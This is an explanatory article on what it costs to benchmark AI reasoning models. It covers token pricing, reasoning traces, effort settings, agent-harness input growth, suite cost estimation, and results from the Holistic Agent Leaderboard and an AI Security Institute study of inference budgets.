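# The cost of testing AI reasoning models, and how to report benchmark scores with their cost

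## Why reasoning models are expensive to test

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was an early example, and the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic now work this way. The chain of thought tends to improve answers to hard problems, but it also costs money, because the companies that sell access to these models charge for all the text a model generates. Testing a model means paying for that text over hundreds or thousands of questions, so a full suite of tests can cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars per model.

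### Benchmarks, attempts and runs

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The tasks may be multiple-choice questions, math problems with one correct answer, or longer jobs such as fixing a software bug. An attempt is one try by one model at one task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, calls this a trial and recommends running several per task because a model's output varies from one try to the next. A run is one pass of one model, in one configuration, through a whole benchmark.

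These words are not standard across the field. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published a best-practice document called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks and "testing run" for everything an evaluator does to a model.

The harness is the software around the model that presents the tasks, supplies tools, manages memory and collects the answers. Engineers at Anthropic separate the evaluation harness, which runs and grades the test, from the agent harness, which lets a model act as an agent, calling tools and working through a task over many steps. An agent's score measures the model and its harness together.

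Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to get a model's best possible performance, for example by rewording instructions or trying other settings. It requires attempts that don't count toward the published score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to do this tuning on separate data, typically 70 to 80% of a benchmark's items, and to take the reported score from the remaining 20 to 30%. These percentages are a rule of thumb, and evaluators can use a smaller share of a large benchmark for tuning.

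### How providers bill for tokens

Language models read and write text in units called tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, or four characters, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. Most evaluators use commercial models through an API, a connection over which the harness sends text to the provider's computers and receives the model's reply. The provider counts input tokens, which are everything the harness sends, and output tokens, which are everything the model generates. Cached input is input that the provider has recently processed and stored so that it can charge less for reading it again.

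A rate card from OpenAI gives the charge for a request as

cost = (input tokens × input rate + cached input tokens × cached rate + output tokens × output rate) ÷ 1,000,000

with each rate in dollars per million tokens. "Input tokens" in this formula has to mean the uncached part. OpenAI's API reports cached tokens inside the input total, as an answer on the company's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, explains, so an evaluator who plugs in the raw total pays for them twice on paper.

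The list price is the publicly advertised rate before any discount. OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* give these for three models of November 2026:

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |

Output costs five times as much as fresh input on all three. The cost of running a benchmark of short questions therefore depends mostly on how much the model writes.

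### The reasoning trace

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) describes how a language model generates text one token at a time, computing each from all the tokens before it. The reasoning trace is the text before the answer, in which the model breaks down the problem and considers different approaches. Its tokens are called reasoning tokens. Producing a reasoning token takes the same kind of computation as producing an answer token, and providers charge the output rate for both.

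Providers charge for reasoning tokens even when the customer never sees the trace. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison called this the most interesting new feature of o1. The API did not return the reasoning tokens, but OpenAI still billed them as output. The practice has continued. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a customer may receive a summary of the trace or nothing, but pays for the full trace either way. The customer does receive a count of the thinking tokens. In one example from that page, they make up 312 of a reply's 348 output tokens.

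Traces can run much longer than that. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. Suppose a benchmark question has a 300-token answer. A model that answers directly generates 300 tokens, while a reasoning model that first writes a 10,000-token trace generates 10,300, about 34 times as many. The table shows what each would cost at the output prices of GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. It leaves out the input, which adds less than a fifth of a cent for a 200-token question.

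| Invented question | Output tokens | Cost of one attempt | 1,000 questions | 1,000 questions, five attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, $10 per million | 300 | $0.003 | $3 | $15 |
| Trace and answer, $10 per million | 10,300 | $0.103 | $103 | $515 |
| Trace and answer, $40 per million | 10,300 | $0.412 | $412 | $2,060 |

An evaluator can cap the number of output tokens, but the cap covers both the reasoning and the answer. If the model reaches the cap while still reasoning, the evaluator pays for the input and reasoning tokens but gets no answer. OpenAI suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens when first working with reasoning models.

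### Reasoning effort

Providers also offer a reasoning effort setting that influences how long the model thinks at each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Claude Fable 5.2 has the same five. A higher level usually increases the number of tokens but doesn't change the price per token.

Anthropic's *Effort* describes the effort setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The model still adjusts to each question, so even at a low level it thinks about a sufficiently difficult one, though less than it would at a higher level. Lower effort also reduces text outside the reasoning trace, because Claude makes fewer and shorter tool calls.

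The amount of thinking a model does at a given effort level also varies between models. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, does a different amount at a given level than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 5. Default levels differ too. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high and Claude Opus 5.5 to medium, so an evaluator who compares the two at their defaults is comparing different effort levels, perhaps without knowing it.

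More effort generally brings better scores, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, though the size of the gain depends on the subject and can be especially large in advanced mathematics. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, tests agents on nine benchmarks and records what each run costs. But higher effort lowered accuracy in most of its runs, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Those tasks involved tools and many steps, so the result may not carry over to mathematics questions.

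### What raises the bill

Longer traces are one reason testing has become expensive. The newest models also often cost more per token, and newer benchmarks use tasks that take many steps. Each of these can raise the cost of an evaluation on its own.

OpenAI's o1 cost more to test than GPT-4o because it produced more tokens and because OpenAI charged more for each one. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports early figures from Artificial Analysis, an organization that tracks the performance and cost of models. On the same seven benchmarks, o1 produced more than 44 million tokens, while GPT-4o, which does not write a reasoning trace, produced about 5.5 million. Testing cost $2,767 for o1 and $109 for GPT-4o, a difference of about 25 times. At equal prices, the extra tokens would have made o1 about eight times as expensive to test. Most of the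 remaining factor of about three comes from the higher price of o1's tokens.

Prices within one company's range can differ by much more than that. OpenAI's list price for a million output tokens is $50 for GPT-6 Astra and 50 cents for GPT-6 Luna. Prices for a given level of ability have been falling, but evaluators mostly want to test the newest and strongest models, which tend to be expensive.

Tasks with tools add to the bill because an agent may take dozens of turns, while a question-and-answer benchmark needs only one request and one reply per question. In a typical turn, the model calls a tool to open a file or a web page, the harness returns the contents, and the model generates its next step. The harness usually sends the conversation history with every new request, and the provider bills that history as input each time. The history can include earlier reasoning. On some Claude models,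 Anthropic keeps the reasoning traces from all previous turns by default, so a customer pays for each trace once as output and again as input on every later turn.

In a hypothetical task of 30 turns, the model writes 1,000 tokens per turn and the tools return another 1,000. The model's output is 30,000 tokens, which costs $1.20 at GPT-6.2 Astra's output price. But each request also includes everything from the earlier turns, so the inputs add up to 870,000 tokens. At the full input price, they cost $6.96, nearly six times as much as the output. Caching reduces this to about 90 cents, including the $10 per million tokens that OpenAI charges to store text for 30 minutes. If a harness uses the cache poorly, or returns whole web pages where a paragraph would do, the input can easily cost more than the model's thinking.

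Tools add to the cost of testing. According to Anthropic, descriptions of browser tools add about 6,600 input tokens to a request to Claude, and web searches cost $10 per thousand, plus the cost of the tokens in the search results. Harnesses differ enough in these costs that the Exgentic project, cited in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, found a 33-fold spread in cost between agent configurations on identical tasks.

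### Costs before reasoning models

Evaluation was already expensive when models answered directly. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), a 2022 paper from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, aimed for breadth. Its core paired 16 scenarios, each a combination of task, subject area and language, with seven categories of measurement, including accuracy. The researchers measured 98 of the 112 possible pairs.

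API fees per model ranged from $85 for OpenAI's code-cushman-001 to $10,926 for AI21's J1-Jumbo. Models with downloadable weights, which the researchers could run on rented or borrowed hardware, took 540 to 4,200 GPU-hours each. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the total for 30 models and 42 scenarios at roughly $100,000. Testing J1-Jumbo alone cost about four times as much as testing o1 on Artificial Analysis's seven benchmarks, so testing an expensive model on a broad suite can cost a lot even if the model produces no reasoning trace.

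It can be hard to tell from a total cost how much of it is due to reasoning. *MedHELM* (2025), a later suite in the same family that covers 35 medical benchmarks, estimates $1,722 for the reasoning model o3-mini. Its estimates for two models that do not reason are $805 for GPT-4o mini and $1,571 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The estimates include the fees of the language models that grade the answers. They are also upper bounds, because they assume that every reply fills its maximum permitted length, so they cannot show how many tokens the reasoning models used.

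### Checking scores and comparing them

High bills reduce the number of people who can check a score. A developer usually pays for the tests it publishes from a budget that also covers training, while a university group or a journalist has to find money for the test alone. A single run of GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, can cost $2,829 with a leading model. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* compares that to a graduate student's annual travel budget. Smaller tests would cost less, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats it as an open question whether less compute-intensive versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

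Reasoning models also make scores harder to compare. When every model answered directly, two scores on the same benchmark came from roughly similar amounts of work per question. Now one model may have written thirty times as much as the other, or the same model may appear twice at different levels of effort. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on websites, one combination of harness and model reached 40% accuracy for $1,577 and another reached 42% for $171. A table that listed only accuracy would make them look nearly equal. Some organizations therefore publish cost alongside accuracy. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, plots scores on its reasoning puzzles against the cost per task.

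Adding the cost makes the choice clear in the Mind2Web case, where the better system is also cheaper, but not when a cheap model makes more mistakes than an expensive one. Zellinger and Thomson argue that the choice then depends on what a mistake costs the user, and they add that amount and a price for waiting time to the cost of the tokens. In the invented question above, the trace adds 10 cents per attempt at the lower price. If it raises the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 90%, it is worth paying for once a mistake costs more than about 33 cents. In their own tests on difficult mathematics problems, reasoning models were the better choice once a mistake cost more than one cent. With waiting time priced at $10 a minute, that threshold rose to $10.

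## Estimating the bill for a full benchmark suite

A benchmark suite is a group of benchmarks that an evaluator runs on the same model. Its cost is the price of an average attempt on each benchmark times the number of attempts, plus what the evaluator spends on grading and computers. For one model at one effort setting:

cost of the suite = sum over benchmarks of [tasks × attempts per task × (uncached input tokens × input price + cached input tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000 + grading cost + machine cost]

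The token counts are averages for a whole attempt, which may consist of dozens of requests. Prices are in dollars per million tokens. Costs often differ between models and effort settings, so it is safer to calculate each combination separately and add them up. If the costs are all about the same, the evaluator can multiply one result by the number of models and the number of settings.

### Tasks, attempts and prices

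The suite's design determines the number of tasks and attempts. Artificial Analysis compares models using its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of scores on nine benchmarks. In version 5.0.1, testing one model at one setting takes 6,252 attempts.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Tasks | Attempts per task | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answers knowledge questions | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
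| HLE-Diamond | Answers hard exam questions | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Works across simulated business apps | 657 | 1 | 657 |
| GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long documents | 100 | 5 | 500 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes open-source code | 132 | 3 | 396 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Does scientific research in a terminal | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves physics problems | 40 | 5 | 200 |
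| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Completes tasks in a terminal | 66 | 3 | 198 |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Prepares files for business projects | 91 | 1 | 91 |

Prices come from the provider's price list. The formula leaves out the premium that some providers charge for storing text in the cache. For GPT-6 Astra, this premium is 25% of the input price, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. An evaluator who uses caching heavily should count stored tokens separately, at their own price.

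Effort settings can change the bill greatly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 at all five settings on an earlier version of the index. The model produced 13.1 million output tokens at low effort and 143.7 million at max. At $50 per million tokens, the output costs $655 at low and $7,185 at max. The total bill varies less than the output, probably because the model must read the task and the tool results even at low effort. On version 5 of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* reports a cost per task that varies by a factor of up to 2.9 between settings.

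### Running a pilot

Token counts are the hardest part of the bill to predict, so evaluators usually estimate them with a pilot. They run 20 to 50 randomly chosen tasks from each benchmark at each effort setting, then average the token counts that the API returns. A simple margin of error for each average is two standard errors, where the standard error is the standard deviation of the pilot's token counts divided by the square root of the number of tasks.

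Data from *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which a model operates a Linux desktop, suggest how large this margin should be. Attempts took 55 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 33 and a range of 5 to 149. With that much variation, an evaluator should add about 27% to the average number of steps measured in a pilot of 20 tasks, 22% for a pilot of 30 and 17% for a pilot of 50.

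This margin can be too small when a few traces are very long. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, of which 980 take 5,000 output tokens each and 20 take 100,000. At $40 per million tokens, the output costs $276. A pilot of 30 questions has a 54% chance of including none of the long ones. A pilot that missed them would give an estimate of $200. Its standard error would be zero because all 30 traces were equally long, so the evaluator would have no sign that the estimate was too low.

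The limit on output tokens puts an upper bound on the cost of the output. With a limit of 100,000 tokens per question, that bound is $4,000 in this example, far more than the likely bill. A more practical safeguard is to run the full benchmark in random order and redo the estimate after the first hundred questions, when the chance of having missed all the long traces has fallen to 12%. Choosing the limit is a separate decision because it also affects the score.

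### Grading and machines

A program can check some answers at almost no cost. For others, evaluators use a language model as a judge and pay for its tokens too. GDP.pdf, for example, has 1,275 grading criteria for its 100 tasks, so five attempts per task require 6,375 judgments for each model tested.

The formula also works for judge models. To grade OSWorld-Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort used 144,566 input tokens and 12,004 output tokens per task. At $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, this costs 82 cents per task, or $249.59 for all 305 tasks. Wang and colleagues report $249.60.

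The judge's share of the bill depends on the model under test. Claude Opus 5 costs $3.36 per task to run on OSWorld-Pro, so the judge adds about a quarter to the bill. GPT-5.6 Luna costs 51 cents per task, which is less than the judge. Using Luna without reasoning as the judge would cut the cost of grading the whole benchmark to $9.53, but it correctly identified whether the agent had completed a subgoal only 84.3% of the time, compared to 94.1% for Sol at max effort.

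Grading can be the largest item on the bill. PaperBench asks an agent to replicate 20 machine learning papers. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates the API fees for an o1-based agent at about $8,000, and grading at $1,320 with o3-mini as the judge. With o1 as the judge, grading would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in total.

Machine costs matter most when the agent has to train models. In MLE-Bench, an agent enters 75 machine learning competitions and has 24 hours on one GPU for each. That is 1,800 GPU-hours, or $2,700 at $1.50 an hour. In one run, OpenAI's o1-preview used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens, which would cost about $2,800 at o1's prices. GPU rental would be about half of the total cost.

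### The bills for o1 and GPT-4o

In 2025, Artificial Analysis paid $2,767 to test o1 and $109 to test GPT-4o on its suite of seven benchmarks. According to Artificial Analysis' *o1*, o1's list price was $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. The 44 million output tokens o1 generated therefore cost $2,640, or 95% of its bill. The remaining $127 would pay for about 8.5 million input tokens.

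Dividing each bill by the number of output tokens gives an overall rate of $62.89 per million for o1 and $19.82 for GPT-4o. With these rates, the difference of $2,658 between the bills has three parts:

| Reason for the difference | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| More tokens, at GPT-4o's rate | 38.5 million × $19.82 | $763 |
| Higher rate, on GPT-4o's tokens | 5.5 million × $43.07 | $237 |
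| Higher rate on the additional tokens | 38.5 million × $43.07 | $1,658 |

The largest part exists only because o1 both wrote more and cost more per token. If OpenAI had sold o1 at GPT-4o's rate, the test would have cost $872. These rates include the cost of input, so GPT-4o's list price for output must have been below $19.82. Input makes up a larger share of the bill when a model writes less, so the gap in list prices for output was probably a little larger than the rates suggest.

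Some reasoning models cost much less to test than others. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* gives $1,485 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, $345 for o3-mini at high effort and $141 for o1-mini, which is not much more than for GPT-4o. Artificial Analysis spent about $5,200 on 12 reasoning models, an average of $433 each, and $2,400 on more than 80 non-reasoning models, an average of at most $30 each. Testing o1-pro would have cost far more, because OpenAI charged $600 per million output tokens for it. If it had written as much as o1, its output alone would have cost $26,400.

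### The bill in late 2026

The total cost of running the full suite on a leading model fell during 2025, then rose well above the original figure for o1. The late 2025 figures come from *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, and the June 2026 figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*.

| Date | Model | Output tokens | Cost of the suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | o1 | 44 million | $2,767 |
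| Late 2025 | GPT-5.1, high | 81 million | $859 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, high | 92 million | $1,201 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 48 million | $1,498 |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, max | not given | $4,970 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | not given | $9,940 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, max | 275 million | at least $16,660 |

The last figure is calculated from token counts and prices. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens for the index. The output costs $11,000 at list price. If all the input came from the cache, at 20 cents per million tokens, it would cost another $5,660. The true bill must be higher, because text is billed at a higher price the first time the model processes it. Each 1% of the input that doesn't come from the cache adds at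 least $2,200. Without any caching, the total would be about $237,000.

GPT-6 Astra, another leading model, is cheaper to test. At max effort, it produced 54.3 million output tokens on the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Those tokens cost $2,715, about a quarter of what Fable 5.2's output costs, even though Astra's price per token is higher.

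The rows of the table cover different versions of the suite. Artificial Analysis has changed the suite several times, most recently in October 2026, when it added FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science and removed three older benchmarks (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In mid-June, it also began to report cached input and its effect on cost (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and the June figures in the table predate that change. The rise in cost therefore reflects harder tasks and different accounting as well as the models themselves.

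The most striking change is in the ratio of input to output tokens, which went from about 1:5 for o1 in the 2025 suite to 103:1 for Fable 5.2.

### Why agents read so much

Most of that input comes from tasks with tools. Of the 6,252 attempts in the index, 4,000 are for single questions and 500 are for questions about a document. If the other 1,752 attempts account for nearly all the input, Fable 5.2 processed an average of about 16 million tokens in each. Most of this is conversation history that the harness resends every turn.

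Suppose the conversation starts with S tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, and each turn adds g tokens of model output and tool results. On the first turn the model reads S tokens, on the second S + g, on the third S + 2g, and so on. After T turns the total is

total input = T × S + g × T × (T − 1) ÷ 2

The second part grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, so doubling the turns in a long task nearly quadruples the input.

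A task might start with 10,000 tokens of instructions and add 2,000 tokens per turn, half of them written by the model. After 50 turns, the model has written 50,000 tokens and read 2.95 million. At Anthropic's prices for Fable 5.2, the output costs $2.00 and the input costs $23.60 without caching. With caching, the evaluator pays to store 108,000 tokens once, then pays a much lower price each time the model rereads them. If storing tokens costs 25% more than ordinary input, as it did for Fable 5.1, storage costs $1.08 and rereading costs $0.57.

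| Turns | Total input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190,000 | $1.92 | $0.71 |
| 25 | 850,000 | $7.80 | $1.74 |
| 50 | 2,950,000 | $25.60 | $3.65 |
| 100 | 10,900,000 | $91.20 | $8.22 |

For 300 such tasks of 50 turns each, the bill is $7,680 without caching and about $1,090 with it. Caching reduces the price of repeated input by a factor of 40, but the input still grows with the square of the number of turns.

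These savings depend on the cache working every time. Providers keep stored text for a limited period, and a slow tool call can outlast it. If that happens just before the last of the 50 turns, the evaluator pays to store the entire conversation again, which adds about $1.04, more than a quarter of the cost of the attempt. Because the share of input that comes from the cache can vary like this, Artificial Analysis calculates its costs from regular measurements of each model's typical cache use, not from the cache use during the test.

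The price of cached input also affects the bill. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it lowered that price from $1 to 25 cents per million tokens. According to Artificial Analysis, this reduced the average cost of a task in the index from about $5.16 to $3.76.

In the pilot, the evaluator should record the total tokens of each attempt and average those totals, rather than put the average number of turns into the formula for total input. Repeated input grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, so long attempts add more to the bill than short ones save. With the variation in OSWorld-Pro, where attempts averaged 55 steps, the true repeated input would be about 37% higher than an estimate based on the average.

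### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed public record of what agent evaluations cost. It covers 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The attempts cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each.

Costs varied widely around that average. A run of ScienceAgentBench, which tests data analysis, cost an average of $13, while a run of Online Mind2Web cost more than $450. The researchers did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they estimated the cost at about $20,000, half as much as everything else combined.

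Costs also vary widely within a benchmark, depending on the model, the agent harness and the effort setting. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives the following ranges for HAL's results as of April 2026.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Cheapest run | Most expensive run | Most expensive run, per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | $0.19 | $77 | $0.75 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | $2 | $510 | $11.33 |
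| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | $4 | $1,600 | $32.00 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | $5 | $1,610 | $5.37 |

The highest figure is $2,829 for a run of GAIA, before any savings from caching, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026). That paper finds that testing one agent on eight HAL benchmarks costs a median of about $800. An evaluator who budgets for a typical agent can therefore spend more than the whole suite's budget on one GAIA run with an expensive agent.

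Higher spending often didn't produce better results. On GAIA, one agent built on OpenAI's o3 cost $2,828 and scored 28.5%, while another agent cost $1,686 and scored 57.6%. On ScienceAgentBench, o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost of GPT-5, which scored 30%. On Online Mind2Web, one agent cost $171 and another cost $1,577. Kapoor and colleagues use this ninefold gap to illustrate the effect of the agent harness, but the two agents also used different models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the harness may explain only part of the gap.

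The researchers also plotted a cost–score frontier for each benchmark. A system is generally on such a frontier if no other tested system beats it on cost or score while at least matching it on the other. HAL's frontier is stricter because it also counts mixtures, such as using one agent for 30% of tasks and another for 70%, so a system can miss it even if no single competitor beats that system. The most expensive run was on the frontier in only one of nine benchmarks, while the inexpensive Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it in seven.

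According to its abstract, the HAL paper found that higher effort lowered accuracy in most runs, but the detailed results only weakly support this. HAL compared lower and higher effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and accuracy was equal or lower at the higher setting in 21 of them. If effort made no difference and there were no ties, a result at least this lopsided would occur about one time in five. For the Claude models, "high" effort meant a reasoning budget of only 4,096 tokens, which is small by current standards. The results are a good reason not to assume that a higher setting will improve an agent's score, but they don't show that it generally lowers the score.

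The researchers paid for some results they could not use. They ran one harness on TAU-bench, a customer service benchmark, then discovered that the harness's instructions contained examples from the test, so they excluded those runs. A budget needs room for such mistakes. It also needs to cover staff time, which the formula leaves out. Before HAL, setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week.

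HAL's data had grown to 29,923 attempts and 54 models by October 2026, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026). Only nine of those models appear on every benchmark, and many combinations of model, harness and benchmark are missing because agent evaluations are expensive.

Most of these costs are for a single attempt at each task, which is weak evidence of whether an agent would succeed again. On one customer service benchmark, an agent's score can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when it has to succeed consistently over eight runs. The number of repeats needed depends on the purpose of the test, but the cost rises in proportion to it. Eight attempts per task would raise the cost of the original HAL study from $40,000 to about $320,000, and the cost of testing one agent on PaperBench from about $9,500 to $76,000. Running Claude Opus 4.1 eight times on Online Mind2Web, the test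 that HAL's researchers skipped, would cost about $160,000.

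## Deciding how much thinking to pay for

An inference budget is the limit on the tokens, dollars or time that a model may use on one attempt. If it is too small, the model may run out of tokens on a task it could have finished, and the evaluator records a failure. If it is too large, the evaluator can pay for millions of tokens that don't change the score. The best size depends on the benchmark, the model and the purpose of the test, so evaluators usually have to run part of the test to find it.

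### When the budget decides the score

*AutoDataBench* (2026) is a benchmark in which an agent writes tasks for another model and has to get their difficulty right. With 45 minutes per attempt, the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 0.184. To find out whether it lacked ability or time, the researchers gave it 180 minutes, and its score rose to 0.541. The agent can only learn how hard a draft task is by running the other model on it, and then it has to adjust the draft. 45 minutes left too little time for that.

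Token limits can have the same effect, though the effect is easy to overestimate. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), GPT-5 solved 25% of them with a budget of 100,000 tokens and ran over that budget on 3%. With ten times the budget, it solved 29% and never ran out. That is about 12 more of the 290 problems, but the smaller budget had stopped the model on only about nine, so some of the gain was probably chance.

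More time doesn't help every model equally. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports tests in which agents had up to 32 times the usual time limit on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in a computer terminal. Most of the gap in scores between harnesses came from the time limit, because the slower ones needed longer to solve the same tasks. Smaller open-weight models also solved more tasks with more time, but levelled off at lower scores.

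With a fixed token budget, agents run out first on long tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *More compute, more capability* that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. The relationship is loose, and AISI has checked it only for cybersecurity and software tasks, but it gives evaluators a first guess at the budget. For example, a limit of 100,000 tokens is probably too low for a benchmark of tasks that take a person an hour.

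### The AI Security Institute's experiment

In June 2026, McFadyen, Jorgensen and other AISI researchers published *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, which tested how budgets affect the scores of six models on five benchmarks. The models were three generations each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). The benchmarks were Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering), FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and HealthBench (medical conversations that a language model grades against physicians' criteria).

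All the models used the same harness, which gave them far more room than usual in three ways:

- Each attempt could use 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. This total includes input, so the resent conversation history counts toward it.
- When the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced earlier turns with a summary written by the model. This is called context compaction, and it lets an attempt continue after the model would otherwise have run out of room.
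- The model could submit an answer up to 999 times per attempt. If it submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row, the harness ended the attempt.

Each model made five attempts at every task in each of two conditions. In the first, the harness replied to every submission, right or wrong, with "Your answer has been saved". In the second, called oracle feedback, the harness told the model whether its answer was correct and ended the attempt at the first correct answer. On HealthBench, it gave the model its score in points instead. Across all models and 398 tasks, there were 23,880 attempts.

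The researchers also needed to know what budget evaluators normally use, but of the 61 publications they checked, 42 gave no token limit and 57 gave no cost limit. For Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, where the usual limits are on time or turns, they estimated how many tokens their own models had used by the time they reached those limits.

### Gains beyond the usual budget

The table shows how much the average score rose between the usual budget and the cap. The figure after ± is the spread across models. The last column divides the gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget, which makes benchmarks with very different budget increases easier to compare.

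| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget, tokens | Cap, tokens | Gain, percentage points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
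| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

On HealthBench, a budget 625 times larger barely changed scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, an evaluator who stops at 64,000 tokens misses nearly 12 points on average. On that benchmark and FrontierMath, the spread in gains is almost as large as the gains, so some models gained much more than others.

Scores on Terminal-Bench were still rising almost as fast per tenfold increase in budget as on FrontierMath. Extra budget seems to matter little on Terminal-Bench only because the comparison starts at 7.3 million tokens, close to the cap. The usual range is 932,000 to 7.3 million tokens, so an evaluator who uses a budget near the bottom probably misses far more than 1.3 points.

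Resubmission raised scores on every benchmark. The best result beat the first submission by 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, 14.2 on HealthBench, 10.4 on Terminal-Bench and 6.4 on FrontierMath. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission therefore helped much more than the extra 14 million tokens.

These gains are larger than most users would see. The researchers pooled runs with and without feedback on whether an answer was correct, and ordinary users rarely get such feedback. It is more realistic for programming, where a user can run tests, than for open-ended expert questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain from the larger budget was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. Even without feedback, an attempt counted as solved if any of its submissions was correct, including one that the model later replaced with a wrong answer. Counting only the first or last submission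 lowered the results on most benchmarks.

The task samples were also small. FrontierMath had only 12 problems, so its gain of 11.7 points means each model solved about one and a half more problems on average. These problems were public, and the newer models may have seen some of them in training. McFadyen and colleagues used a single, fairly simple harness, so a better one might produce higher scores on the same budget, including on HealthBench.

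### Do newer models gain more?

At the largest budgets, newer models generally scored higher. McFadyen and colleagues measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if every newer model beats every older one and around 0 if release date makes no difference. The correlation was 0.87 on Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath, 0.73 on Humanity's Last Exam, 0.41 on SWE-Bench Pro and 0.07 on HealthBench. It was 0.94 on a set of 71 cybersecurity tasks that AISI had already run with ten models.

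It is less certain whether newer models also gain more from each additional token. Newer models' scores rose clearly faster with added tokens on three of these six benchmarks, with correlations of 0.94 on the cybersecurity tasks and 0.60 on Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath. On the other three, the correlations were between −0.07 and 0.20. With only six models, chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.60, positive or negative, about one time in seven, so only the cybersecurity result is strong.

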